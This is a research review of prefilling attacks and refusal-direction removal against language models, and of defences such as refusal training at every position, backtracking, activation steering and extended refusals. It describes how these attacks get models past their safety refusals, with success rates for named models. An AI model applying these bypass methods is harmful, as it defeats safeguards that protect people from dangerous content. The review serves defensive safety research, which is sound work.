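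A model could also protect itself by detecting the tampering. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues investigated whether frontier models can tell when someone has inserted or edited their earlier messages. TrendAI cites research suggesting that some newer models, particularly Claude 4.5 Opus, can detect an inserted opening.

### Prefilling a model's reasoning

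When a model reasons before it answers, an attacker can prefill either the reasoning or the final answer. Struppek and colleagues started with the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models typically wrote the harmful content there, often as organised instructions or working code, and then often refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successful attacks. That seems right for open-weight models, because whoever runs one can read the harmful content in its reasoning, however the final refusal is worded.

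When Struppek and colleagues prefilled GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, the attack succeeded on only 25% of requests, even with all strategies allowed. The model usually wrote a short explanation of why the request was not allowed and then refused. Of the study's results, this one most supports the idea that giving reasons makes refusals more robust, although it doesn't show that the explanation caused the refusal.

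Reasoning protected GPT-OSS only when the model wrote it itself. An attacker who left the reasoning empty and prefilled the final answer succeeded on at least 99% of requests. An attacker who imitated the model's own safety assessment, but concluded that the request was safe, succeeded on 92%.

Leaving out the reasoning also made the model worse at hard problems. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 96% without prefilling and fell by 10 to 54 points, depending on the opening. With the imitated safety assessment, it fell by only about 5 points. The lower accuracy may not matter to an attacker who wants factual information, since providing it often takes little reasoning.

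### What happens inside the model

One possible explanation is that the forced opening stops the model from recognising the request as harmful. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested this on four small chat models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe estimated how harmful each request was from the activations at its last token.

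Prefilling reduced the refusals of one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 100% to 3%. The requests it complied with still had an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. Kwon points out that part of this result is guaranteed, because the model processes the request first, so the prefilled text can't change the activations for the request. But the result does show that the model complied with requests that its activations clearly identified as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that the signs of harm became easier to read as a harmful answer went on, provided that the researchers inserted the special tokens that normally mark the start of a model's turn.

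Kwon then changed the model's activations during the attack to see what would bring the refusal back. There were three kinds of change:

- Adding the harm direction, the direction in the activations that the probe uses to recognise harm.
- Adding the refusing state. Kwon averaged the activations early in the answer when the model refused normally, subtracted the average when prefilling made it comply, and added the difference to new attacked answers.
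- Cutting attention to the opening. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it writes the next one, and Kwon blocked it between the new tokens and the prefilled ones.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused while under attack. Without any change, it refused 3% or fewer.

| Change | Early part of the answer | Whole answer | Control |
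|---|---|---|---|
| Add the harm direction | 42 | 41 | About 14, with random directions |
| Add the refusing state | 74 | 78 | 0, with a random direction |
| Cut attention to the opening | 24 | 29 | 1, with equal attention cut elsewhere |

The interventions worked mainly in the early part of the answer, which for the harm direction meant the opening and roughly the first seven tokens the model wrote. Adding that direction only to the second half restored refusal in just 6% of cases, even at double strength, and adding it at a single token at the start restored refusal in 9%. Cutting attention later in the answer had almost no effect.

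The refusing state gave the strongest result. Kwon computed it from 260 requests and tested it on 100 others, so the model was not just repeating refusals from the requests used to compute it. The state raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%. The same procedure restored 69% of refusals in a second model, Phi-3-mini.

Cutting attention to the opening raised the refusal rate from 3% to 24%, which shows that the model keeps drawing on the opening as it writes. The rate of harmful instructions fell by more, from 51% to 18%, so some answers became harmless without becoming refusals.

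Most of the effect of prefilling seems to come from language models' ordinary tendency to continue the text they are given, rather than from the opening suppressing a safety mechanism. Kwon repeated the experiment on the base version of the model, which had no safety training and so had no such mechanism to suppress. Cutting attention to the opening still reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while cutting an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The results were similar for a 7-billion-parameter base model. Safety training did make some difference. When Kwon cut the attention, the chat model shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusing words as the base model did.

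This also fits what Struppek and colleagues found about specific openings. In Kwon's tests, refusal was harder to restore when the opening more clearly set up a harmful answer. Adding the harm direction restored refusal in 86% of cases after a very short agreeing opening, but in at most 12% after a long one that promised detailed instructions.

Kwon detected refusals by keyword matching, which can be badly misleading, but also checked the content of 50 attacked answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Of these, 48 were not refusals, and 45 of those contained real harmful content. Model size is a bigger concern, because Kwon ran the full set of interventions on only two models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. In a 7-billion-parameter chat model, prefilling was less effective to begin with, and cutting attention reduced harmful content but did not clearly restore refusals.

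### What this means for explained refusals

Prefilling replaces the start of the model's answer with the attacker's text, whatever form the model's refusals take. If a model normally writes "I can't help with that" and then gives its reasons, prefilling skips the first sentence and the reasons never get written. A model that opens with its reasons has the same problem.

A reason can therefore help only if training on it changed what the model does later, after a harmful answer has begun. Standard training doesn't aim at this. For a refusal $r$, it minimises

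$$-\sum_t \log P(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}),$$

so the model learns to predict each token of the refusal from the request and the refusal so far. Adding a fifty-token explanation adds fifty terms to the sum, but in every one of them the preceding text is part of a refusal. None of them teaches the model what to do after the first line of a harmful answer.

Explanations might still help indirectly, for example if learning to write them made the model rely more on what is harmful about a request throughout its answer. Kim and Kim's results on harmless questions make this plausible but don't test it. The limited evidence from existing models isn't encouraging. Qi and colleagues quote a 325-token refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat that starts giving reasons in its second sentence, yet five prefilled tokens were often enough to get a harmful answer from that model.

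Changing where the refusal appears in the training examples had a much larger effect. Qi and colleagues trained the same model on examples in which a refusal follows the start of a harmful answer, and the five-token attack then succeeded 3% of the time instead of 42%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) likewise found that prefilling was less effective after training that suppressed harmful text well beyond the opening tokens.

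## Does a model need a reason to stop partway through a harmful answer?

A model can learn to stop partway through a harmful answer without learning to explain why, and several defences against prefilling work this way. They make the model switch to a refusal after the answer has begun, and the switch can be a single word, a signal the user never sees or a change to the model's activations. It is harder to tell whether adding an explanation would help further, because no published comparison changes only the explanation.

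### Refusals that come after "however"

The simplest of these defences needs no training. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, put a few sample conversations in the prompt before the harmful request. In one version the sample answers refused immediately, and in the other they began to comply, then switched to refusing with a word such as "however".

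Samples of immediate refusals often had little or no effect. With six prefilled tokens, Vicuna-7B complied with 93% of AdvBench requests when given no samples, 94% when given samples of immediate refusals, and 15% when the sample refusals came after a turn. Falcon-7B's compliance rate fell from 87% to 28% with immediate refusals and to 1% with the turn. Mistral-7B's rate changed much less, from 95% to 93% and 85%. Increasing the number of samples from 2 to 16 made refusals with the turn more effective but had little or no effect on the results with immediate refusals.

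The samples with a turn also made most of the models refuse more harmless requests, and larger models did no better. The protection weakened when the researchers combined prefilling with other jailbreaks. On another set of requests, Vicuna-7B complied with 10% under prefilling alone and with 72 to 78% under the combined attacks.

### One word at every position

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, counted where refusals appear in answers to 800 attacked requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused within the first five tokens 478 times and later only twice.

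Their method, decoupled refusal training, teaches the model to refuse at any point. Each training example has a harmful request $q$, a refusal $r$ and a harmful answer $h$, which came from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained to comply. One part of the training cuts the harmful answer after a random number of tokens and has the model write the whole refusal from there. The other part goes through the harmful answer token by token and, at every position, trains the model to write "sorry" next. The training minimises

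$$-\log P(r \mid q, h_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log P(\text{sorry} \mid q, h_{<t}).$$

The harmful tokens appear only as context, so the model doesn't learn to write them. If the harmful answer is 200 tokens long, the first term gives the model one example of the switch and the second gives it 200.

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B on 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary ones. They read the answers themselves to decide which attacks had worked. The attack closest to prefilling removes the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, so the model treats the request as text to complete. A second attack hides the request in a programming task, where the harm becomes clear only as the model writes. A third uses another model to rewrite the request repeatedly. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

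| Training | Text completion | Programming task | Rewritten request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 95 | 86 | 76 |
| Full refusal after one random cut | 25 | 88 | 78 |
| Ordinary refusals, plus "sorry" at every position | 5 | 28 | 36 |
| Full refusal after a cut, plus "sorry" at every position | 4 | 22 | 24 |

Training a model to switch to the single word "sorry" at every token of every harmful answer worked far better than training it to give a full refusal after the answer is cut off at one point. Because the two methods also differ in how many switch points they train, this doesn't show that shorter refusals are better. But it's hard to see how an explanation could be essential if training on "sorry" alone reduces the completion attack's success rate to 5%.

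Exposure to harmful answers alone doesn't explain the result. Yuan and colleagues also used the same data for preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. The completion attack still succeeded 85% of the time, and the programming attack 88%.

The method raised false refusals on XSTest from 19% to 64%. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data lowered them to 18%, while average attack success across all six attacks rose from 9% to 13%. After ordinary training, average attack success was 71%. The remaining test questions came from the same collection as the added examples, so false refusals on other harmless requests could be higher.

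With such a short refusal, the model might apologise and then answer anyway. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports this in a model fine-tuned on harmful data. In one group of ten requests, nine answers opened with a refusal and went on to harmful content. The paper's proposed defence therefore trains the model on the complete refusal as well as on the decision to start one.

The best argument for including a reason is probably that it could help a model stop partway through a harmful answer. Kwon found that prefilling works largely because models continue whatever text they are given, and two sentences about why a request is harmful give the model more refusing text to continue than "sorry" does. Yuan and colleagues' model didn't seem to need a reason, though. When they prefilled an apology followed by a promise to answer anyway, it stayed safe on every request they tried. It also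 tended to stop early, since counting any harmful step as a success for the attacker raised the average success rate across the six attacks only from 8.8% to 9.5%.

### Training the model to match its own first word

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) reached a similar method from a different starting point. Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same way with and without some interference, in this case a prefilled opening.

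The version that worked compares the model's outputs. The researchers record the probabilities the original model gives to its first token when nobody has prefilled anything, $p_{\text{clean}}$. They then train the model to give the same probabilities at every position along the prefilled text:

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, q_t\big),$$

where $T$ is the set of those positions and $q_t$ is the trained model's prediction at position $t$. If the model would normally open with the "I" of "I can't", it learns to be ready to write "I" after each token of the harmful opening. A small extra term trains it on ordinary refusals, to stop it from learning to comply both with and without the prefill.

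Gautam and colleagues found that prefilling raised compliance by 52 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 36 for Gemma-3-27B before training, and by zero for both after training. They used only 50 requests, so they could easily have missed a true increase of a few points. Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell only slightly, from 59.4% to 58.6%, but that test doesn't measure false refusals.

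The other three versions compare the model's internal states over the tokens of the request: its attention patterns, its overall activations at each layer, or the activations inside one type of sub-layer. This can't work for prefilling, because a prefilled opening doesn't change those states, so the training has nothing to correct. Matching attention patterns left the increase at 46 points for Llama and 36 for Gemma. Matching overall activations left it at 50 for Llama and raised it to 80 for Gemma, more than double the figure with no defence. The sub-layer version made the model less coherent when used alone, and reduced the increase to zero only when combined with output matching.

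All four versions used the same requests and prefills, so comparing them gives unusually clear evidence about whether it matters where training acts. Training removed the effect of the attack when it acted on the model's predictions after the prefilled opening, but not when it was confined to the request.

### Throwing the answer away

Decoupled refusal training leaves the harmful beginning in the answer, but backtracking removes it. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that can write a special reset token. The software that serves the model then deletes everything up to that token from the answer. The deleted text stays in the model's context while it writes a new answer, but the user sees only the new answer.

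The researchers first trained the model on unsafe beginnings followed by a reset and a safe answer, using a safety classifier to make sure that each beginning was already recognisably unsafe. They then used preference training to teach the model to favour this sequence over a complete unsafe answer. They also taught it to favour a complete safe answer over a safe beginning followed by a reset and an unsafe answer, which discourages needless resets.

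Llama-3-8B learned to reset almost entirely in the second stage. It reset on 0.2% of the safety test's requests after the first stage alone, compared with 50% after both. How a model practises the switch can evidently matter a lot, even when the text of the switch stays the same.

Against prefilling, backtracking lowered attack success from 50% to 12% on Gemma-2-2B and from 85% to 3% on Llama-3-8B. The models reset in 93% and 99% of those answers, respectively. Backtracking also helped when each request was randomly sampled ten times with no other attack. The ordinary Llama model gave at least one unsafe answer to 66% of requests, and the backtracking model to 16%.

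The reset token contains no reason for stopping. The new answer might include one, but the protection doesn't depend on it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a provider could discard the new answer too and return a fixed refusal whenever the model resets.

Backtracking did less well against attacks that change the request. The researchers designed one that searches for extra text to make the model comply and keep the probability of a reset low at every token. It succeeded 28% of the time on Gemma and 21% on Llama. An older attack, which produces long prompts in the style of handmade jailbreaks, succeeded more often, at 60% on Gemma and 37% on Llama.

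Many resets were also unnecessary. Llama reset on half of the requests in the safety test, although the version without backtracking gave unsafe answers to only about 5% of them. On that test, users waited about a second longer to see the first word. On ordinary tasks, the models almost never reset.

All of this assumes that the attacker can't block the reset token or read the deleted text. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can do both, and open-weight models are also the easiest to prefill.

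### Putting the refusal signal back

*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) changes the model's activations, without any training, as the model reads the prefilled text and writes the rest of the answer.

To look inside the model, they use the Jacobian lens, which estimates how an intermediate activation will affect the final output, expressed as probabilities over words. They track words connected with refusing, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and words connected with harm, such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both signals weaken as a prefill gets longer. By the end, the refusal signal has fallen to the level typical of harmless requests, while the harm signal is still above that level. This fits Kwon's finding that models comply with requests their activations mark as harmful.

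The defence has four steps:

1. Just before the prefilled text begins, J-Anchor measures both signals and scores them against their usual levels for harmless requests.
2. If neither signal is unusually high, it does nothing more.
3. Otherwise it sets a target for the refusal signal, based on whichever of the two signals is stronger.
4. At each later token, if the refusal signal is below the target, it adds enough of the refusal direction to make up the difference. Once the model is writing freely, it does this only when the signal has also dropped below its original level.

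In symbols, with $a$ as the position just before the prefill, $z_{a,i}$ as the score there on refusal direction $u_i$, and $z_{a,H}$ as the harm score, the target and the correction to the activation $h_t$ are

$$z_i^{*} = \rho \max(z_{a,i},\, z_{a,H}), \qquad h_t \leftarrow h_t + \lVert h_t \rVert \sum_i \sigma_i \,[\,z_i^{*} - z_{t,i}\,]_+ \, u_i.$$

Here $\rho$ sets the strength, $\sigma_i$ converts the score back to its original scale, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero.

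The table gives percentages without and with J-Anchor. The attacks use StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, and the false refusals are responses to harmless XSTest questions.

| Model | Short prefill | 500-token prefill | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65, then 1 | 90, then 0.3 | 8, then 8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 83, then 0 | 92, then 0 | 12, then 16 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77, then 0.3 | 92, then 0 | 6, then 6 |
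| Qwen3-8B | 68, then 4 | 91, then 12 | 4, then 6 |

In a test where the target ignored the harm signal, the 500-token attack succeeded on 9 to 24% of requests for Qwen3.5-4B, depending on the test set, and on 31 to 44% for Llama. So the information that a request is harmful does help restore the refusal. But that information is already in the model's activations, and J-Anchor uses it without the model having to write it down.

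The evidence that the refusal directions themselves matter is weaker for Gemma. Pushing the activations in random directions left short prefills succeeding 35 to 50% of the time on three other models, but on Gemma it reduced their success rate to 0.3%, almost as much as J-Anchor did.

J-Anchor's advantage over other defences also depends on the judge. One version of *Any-Depth Alignment* uses a classifier to check for harm as the model writes its answer. On Gemma, this version refused 60% of harmless XSTest questions according to one judge and 13% according to another. J-Anchor refused 16% according to both, which is far fewer than the classifier version under the first judge and slightly more under the second.

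The check in step 2 is another weak point, because the model has to detect harm before the answer starts. Yang and colleagues tried 100 multi-turn attacks on Qwen3.5-4B, each ending with a 500-token prefill. The check never detected the danger in 16 of the conversations, and 13 of those 16 ended in a harmful answer, compared with one of the other 84.

### Drafting an answer and then checking it

Answer-Then-Check relies on reasons more than any other defence tested against prefilling. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a model to write a short private summary of the answer it would give, compare that summary with written safety policies, and then either answer or refuse. They argue that a jailbreak can disguise the purpose of a request, but that it usually becomes obvious once the model drafts an answer.

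The user doesn't see the detailed rationale that comes before the refusal. The refusal itself is terse and often the same sentence: "Sorry, I cannot answer as it violates my output policy."

On Llama-3.1-8B, Answer-Then-Check raised the average share of safe answers from 50% to 90% across plain requests and seven types of jailbreak. Adding reinforcement learning, which rewarded safe drafts as well as safe answers, raised it to 99%. A separate test on Qwen2.5-7B suggests that the reasoning contributed. A model trained on 63,000 examples with drafts and checks gave safe answers 75% of the time, compared with 65% for a model trained on 262,000 ordinary examples from the same source. But the model trained with drafts and checks did much worse on one attack, which mutates handmade jailbreak templates. A second judge rated 75% of its answers to that attack safe, compared with 99% for the other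 model.

Cao and colleagues tested prefilling with an empty draft, so the model had nothing to check. The table gives the percentage of safe answers from the version without reinforcement learning.

| Request | No prefill | Empty draft |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 99.4 | 98.7 |
| Rewritten by another model | 89.8 | 78.3 |
| Rewritten to misrepresent its purpose | 96.8 | 95.9 |
| Placed inside nested stories | 99.4 | 97.8 |
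| Average | 96.3 | 92.7 |

The average failure rate doubled from 3.7% to 7.4%, though Cao and colleagues describe the loss of 3.68 points as small. The loss was largest on requests that another model had rewritten, where a draft should be especially useful for revealing the disguised purpose. This is some evidence that the draft helps.

It's also a mild form of prefilling, because the model could still carry out its safety check and nobody had written the start of a harmful answer for it. A harder test would skip the check and prefill the final answer, which is how Struppek and colleagues got past GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. Cao and colleagues also didn't prefill the models they compared theirs with, so we can't tell whether reasoning made the loss smaller.

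On plain requests and the mutated templates, Answer-Then-Check did slightly worse than STAIR-DPO, another method that trains safety reasoning. Two of three judges also rated STAIR-DPO safer against an attack that searches for text to add to the request. Cao and colleagues partly attribute the result on plain requests to the judge, which sometimes marked their model's fixed refusal as unsafe. However, STAIR-DPO answered only 64% of the harmless questions in XSTest, compared with 97% for Answer-Then-Check.

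Before reinforcement learning, the private drafts for plain harmful requests had an average safety score of only 0.62 out of 1, so anyone who could read them might get harmful content even when the final answer was a refusal. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 0.99.

### Does position matter more than reasons?

The results suggest that a model recovers as well with a bare refusal, or with no words at all, as with an explained one. Single-word training, output matching, backtracking and J-Anchor all made large differences without an explanation, and the method with the most reasoning has passed only an easier test. If so, the point in an answer where a model learned to refuse must matter more than what the refusal contains.

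But the figures don't allow a ranking. Even the results on Llama models differ in almost everything else.

| Defence | Reason given | Model | Attack | Result | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled refusal training | None needed | Llama-3-70B | Text completion | Success fell from 95% to 4% | People |
| Output matching | None needed | Llama-3.1-8B | Varied harmful openings | Added compliance fell from 52 points to 0 | GPT-4o-mini |
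| Backtracking | None needed | Llama-3-8B | Short agreeing opening | Success fell from 85% to 3% | Llama Guard 2 |
| J-Anchor | None needed | Llama-3.1-8B | 500-token harmful opening | Success fell from 90% to 0.3% | HarmBench classifier |
| Answer-Then-Check | In private | Llama-3.1-8B | Empty draft | Failures rose from 4% to 7% | Llama Guard 3 |

The first four results compare an attacked model with and without a defence, but the last compares a defended model with and without the attack. The 3% and 7% figures come from different kinds of comparison, so they don't show that reasons make recovery worse.

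These defences show that a model can stop without a reason, but they don't show that a reason adds nothing. Explanations could still help the model recover from openings unlike those in its training, or keep it from returning to the harmful answer after it has apologised.

A controlled experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would take one base model and one set of harmful answers, cut each answer at the same points, and train copies of the model on different continuations:

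- a bare refusing sentence
- the same sentence followed by a reason that names the harm
- the reason alone
- the refusing sentence followed by neutral text as long as the reason
- a reset token with no words

Kim and Kim already have a method for the first three, and applying it after a cut instead of at the start of the answer would be a small change. The neutral text would show whether any benefit came from length. Training a second set of copies on the same continuations, without any harmful text before them, would measure the effect of position.

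Every copy of the model would need to be trained on the same number of switches, with the same weight on each switch. If the training software averages its error over the tokens of each refusal, the weights will differ, because the first token counts for a tenth of a ten-token refusal but a sixtieth of a sixty-token one. Explained refusals could then look worse just because the switch had less weight in training.

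The tests should include openings much longer than those in training, an apology followed by a return to the harmful answer, and harmless requests. They would also need many requests, since reliably telling a 3% success rate from a 6% one takes roughly 750 for each version. Gautam and colleagues used 50. With fewer requests, researchers would do better to choose attacks that still succeed fairly often after training, where reasons could lower the success rate by enough to detect.

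## Do explained refusals make refusal harder to remove from a model's internals?

J-Anchor protects a model by strengthening its refusal direction as it answers. Someone with a copy of the model's parameters can instead delete that direction, and the edited model then answers most harmful requests without a jailbreak. A proposed defence trains models on long refusals that include an ethical reason. It works well in the published tests, but those refusals differ from ordinary ones in several other ways. In other experiments, varying the opening words of refusals or using training that doesn't lengthen them also reduces the damage from deleting the direction.

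### What the refusal direction is

At each layer, a model represents a request as an activation, which is a long list of numbers (2,048 of them in the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2). Such a list is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and harmful requests tend to land in a different region from harmless ones. If $h(x)$ is the activation at the end of request $x$, the refusal direction is the arrow from the average harmless request to the average harmful one:

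$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x),$$

where $H$ is a set of harmful requests and $B$ a set of harmless ones.

The formula doesn't involve refusals, and the two sets also differ in topic and tone, so the direction might have captured only those differences. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested whether it controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they added the direction to the activations, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. When they removed the direction, the models answered harmful requests they had previously refused, and their other abilities barely changed.

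On HarmBench, removing refusal got harmful answers to 79% of requests from Qwen 7B but only 23% from Llama-2 7B. The Llama figure rose to 80% when Arditi and colleagues left out the model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Those instructions include explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that their content doesn't fully explain the difference. In any case, someone who can edit a model's parameters can also leave out its system prompt.

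### Training on longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that refusal is easy to delete because ordinary refusals are short and nearly all alike. ("Abliteration" is the common name for deleting the refusal direction.) They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines, and then gives an ethical reason. In their example, the response to a request about faking email addresses briefly explains what email spoofing is, apologizes and refuses, then warns about identity theft and financial loss.

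They mixed these refusals with 5,711 ordinary requests and answers, and trained three chat models on the combined data. They then deleted from each model the direction whose removal reduced refusals most while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent. All figures in the table are percentages. The table's refusal rates are for responses to 550 harmful questions, and MMLU is a standard test of general knowledge.

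| Model | Refusals in training | Refused before removal | Refused after removal | Coherent after removal | MMLU after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 100 | 20.7 | 100 | 46.8 |
| | Extended | 100 | 92.7 | 89.1 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Original | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100 | 64.0 |
| | Extended | 100 | 90.9 | 98.7 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Original | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100 | 59.6 |
| | Extended | 100 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 54.4 |

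These differences are very large, and a second judge gave similar refusal rates of 89 to 95% for the three extended models after removal. The judges only decided whether an answer was safe, so a garbled answer could count as a refusal. But that can't explain the Llama result, because even if all of the roughly 11% of answers that were incoherent had counted as refusals, about 82% of the answers would still have been coherent and safe.

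The extra training lowered each model's MMLU score by about one point. Removing refusal did most of the damage, lowering Llama's score from 46.4 to 41.8 and nearly doubling the smaller Qwen model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. This leaves the attacker with a worse model. Abu Shairah and colleagues see these losses as a sign that refusal had become more entangled with the model's other abilities. A developer would worry more about false refusals, which they didn't measure even though 43% of the training examples were refusals.

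### Was it the reason?

Abu Shairah and colleagues compare models that had extra safety training with models that had none. They didn't train a copy on short refusals to the same prompts, so some of the benefit could come from extra refusal training of any kind.

Two studies of other defences include something close to the missing control. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave the same Llama-2 chat model extra training on ordinary refusals. Removing the direction then succeeded on 73% of harmful requests, down from 90%. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to keep giving its own existing refusals, including after prefilled openings. With the direction removed, the model's average harm score (from 0 to 1) was 0.43, compared with 0.80 without this training.

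Further refusal training helps by itself, sometimes a lot. It probably doesn't explain the whole gain from extended refusals, because on Llama-2 it produced a gain of 17 points in one study, while extended refusals produced a gain of 72 in the other. The two studies used different requests, judges and amounts of training, so the difference between those gains is only a rough guide to what the extended refusals added.

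The rest of the benefit could still come from something other than the reason, because the extended refusals were also longer, put the refusing sentence later, and opened with words that varied with the topic. Abu Shairah and colleagues didn't train a copy on the same overviews and refusing sentences without the ethical reasons, so their results don't isolate what the reasons contributed.

The position of the refusing sentence may be especially important. Attackers usually measure the refusal direction at the end of the request, before the model has written anything. At that point, the original Llama model is about to write "I cannot", whereas the extended version is about to define email spoofing, which is also how it might start answering a harmless question. The extended version's activations for harmful and harmless requests may therefore differ less at that point than the original's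 do. If so, much of the protection comes from the neutral overview, which contains no reason for refusing.

Abu Shairah and colleagues offer evidence for their explanation that long refusals spread the safety signal over many dimensions. They measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests before and after removal. The distance shrank by 26 to 38% in the original models, but by only 10 to 18% in the extended models. They argue that the extended models can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and so still refuse.

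But the distances don't predict refusal very well. After removal, the distance was 83 in the original Llama model, which refused 21% of requests, and only 61 in the extended one, which refused 93%. In Qwen2.5-3B the distances were similar, at 67 and 72, while the refusal rates were 15% and 91%. Distances in different models aren't strictly comparable, but if distance were the main cause of refusal, the Llama result would be very surprising.

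### Repeated first words

Labunets traces the weakness to the first word of the refusal. To make a first token $r$ more likely, training pushes the model's final activation in the direction

$$w_r - \sum_v p(v)\, w_v,$$

where $w_v$ is the vector that the model uses to score token $v$, and $p(v)$ is the probability it currently gives that token. If every refusal starts with "I", then $w_r$ is the same every time, and thousands of harmful requests all push the activations in much the same direction. An attacker can then undo most of the training by deleting that one direction.

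Stable rank measures how concentrated a set of such pushes is. If each row of a matrix $M$ holds one push, then

$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M \rVert_F^2}{\lVert M \rVert_2^2}.$$

The numerator is the total squared length of all the rows. The denominator is the largest part of that total along any single direction. If all the rows point the same way, the stable rank is 1. If their total squared length is divided equally among eight perpendicular directions, it is 8.

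Labunets proves a simple result for the training targets, meaning the first tokens that the refusals teach. Each target is a row with a 1 in the column for its token and zeros elsewhere. With $N$ refusals, the total squared length is $N$. The single direction that captures most of it is the column of the commonest token, which captures one unit for each refusal that starts with that token. Dividing gives

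$$\text{sr} = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k},$$

where $c_k$ is the number of refusals that start with token $k$ and $f_k$ is their share. If 96 refusals all have the same opening, the stable rank is 1. With eight equally common openings, each appears 12 times, and the stable rank is 8. But if half of the 96 start with "I" and the rest share seven other openings, it is only 2. Adding a few rare openings to a dataset full of "I'm sorry" therefore changes very little.

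This result is exact for the training targets, but how it relates to a model's activations has to be tested. In the released OLMo model, the activations behind refusals had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3 across sets of 60 requests. Labunets then trained the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common openings. The questions were harmless, so the model had no habit of refusing them before training. Labunets compared the versions when each first refused at least 60% of the questions. Versions trained with more openings had a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals when the direction was removed.

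Labunets also followed the versions with 8 and 16 openings throughout training. At their most vulnerable, removal lowered the refusal rate by 55 percentage points with 8 openings and by 37.5 points with 16, a difference of only seven refusals on 40 questions. Vulnerability peaked early in training and then declined, so the amount of training matters as well as the wording.

According to the paper's list of assumptions, all the losses cover only the first token of each answer. If that includes the fine-tuning loss, nothing later in the refusal, including any explanation, could have produced the effect.

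This complicates the claim that the ethical reasons protected Abu Shairah and colleagues' models. In their examples, the original Llama model begins its refusals of quite different requests with "I cannot provide", while an extended refusal begins with the topic. If that holds across the dataset, their training data had far more varied openings than ordinary refusals do, and on Labunets's account, that variety would give some protection even if the reasons contributed nothing.

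How much protection varied openings give is much less clear. The evidence comes from a single model with one billion parameters and a few dozen English prompts, and even the version with 16 openings lost a large share of its refusals. The attacker also measured the direction on the same prompts used to test the attack, so the attack may look stronger than it would on new ones. Labunets doesn't expect varied openings to be a complete defence. Varied refusals can also make a model less safe against direct requests, since Kim and Kim's Mistral model complied with more direct harmful requests after training on varied refusing sentences.

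### Training a model to refuse without the direction

A developer can also protect refusal by deleting the refusal direction during training and teaching the model to refuse anyway. Xie and colleagues propose a method called DeepRefusal that does this. They first measure the direction in the original model. Then, while training the model on ordinary refusals, they delete the direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions. In their preferred setting, they choose each layer half the time and each position within a chosen layer half the time, so the direction is missing at about a quarter of all points. Because the model can't rely on the direction, it has to learn other ways to produce the same refusal.

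They also train the model to refuse after the start of a harmful answer, as Qi and colleagues did. Two comparison models used the same data without deletion, one with these late refusals and one without. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Training | Direction removed, Llama-3-8B | Direction removed, Llama-2-7B | Direction removed, Gemma-7B | Prefilling, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
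| Original chat model | 92.5 | 90.4 | 78.9 | 86.8 |
| Extra refusals | 83.5 | 73.3 | 77.5 | 82.7 |
| Extra refusals, some after a harmful opening | 77.7 | 80.6 | 77.4 | 3.0 |
| DeepRefusal | 0.2 | 36.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Training a model to refuse partway through an answer nearly stopped prefilling attacks but did very little against attacks that remove refusal from the model's internals. When Xie and colleagues left this training out of DeepRefusal, removal attacks never succeeded on Llama-3, but prefilling attacks succeeded 84% of the time. The two attacks evidently exploit different weaknesses, so a developer can infer almost nothing about a model's resistance to removal from a good result against prefilling.

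DeepRefusal succeeded on Llama-3 without longer refusals or better reasons than the comparison models had, since all of them trained on the same data. The result on Llama-2 is much weaker. Attacks using the refusal direction from the original Llama-2 model no longer worked at all on the defended one, but attacks using a new direction measured in the defended model succeeded 37% of the time. Some of the refusal behaviour seems to have moved to a new direction that an attacker could find in the same way.

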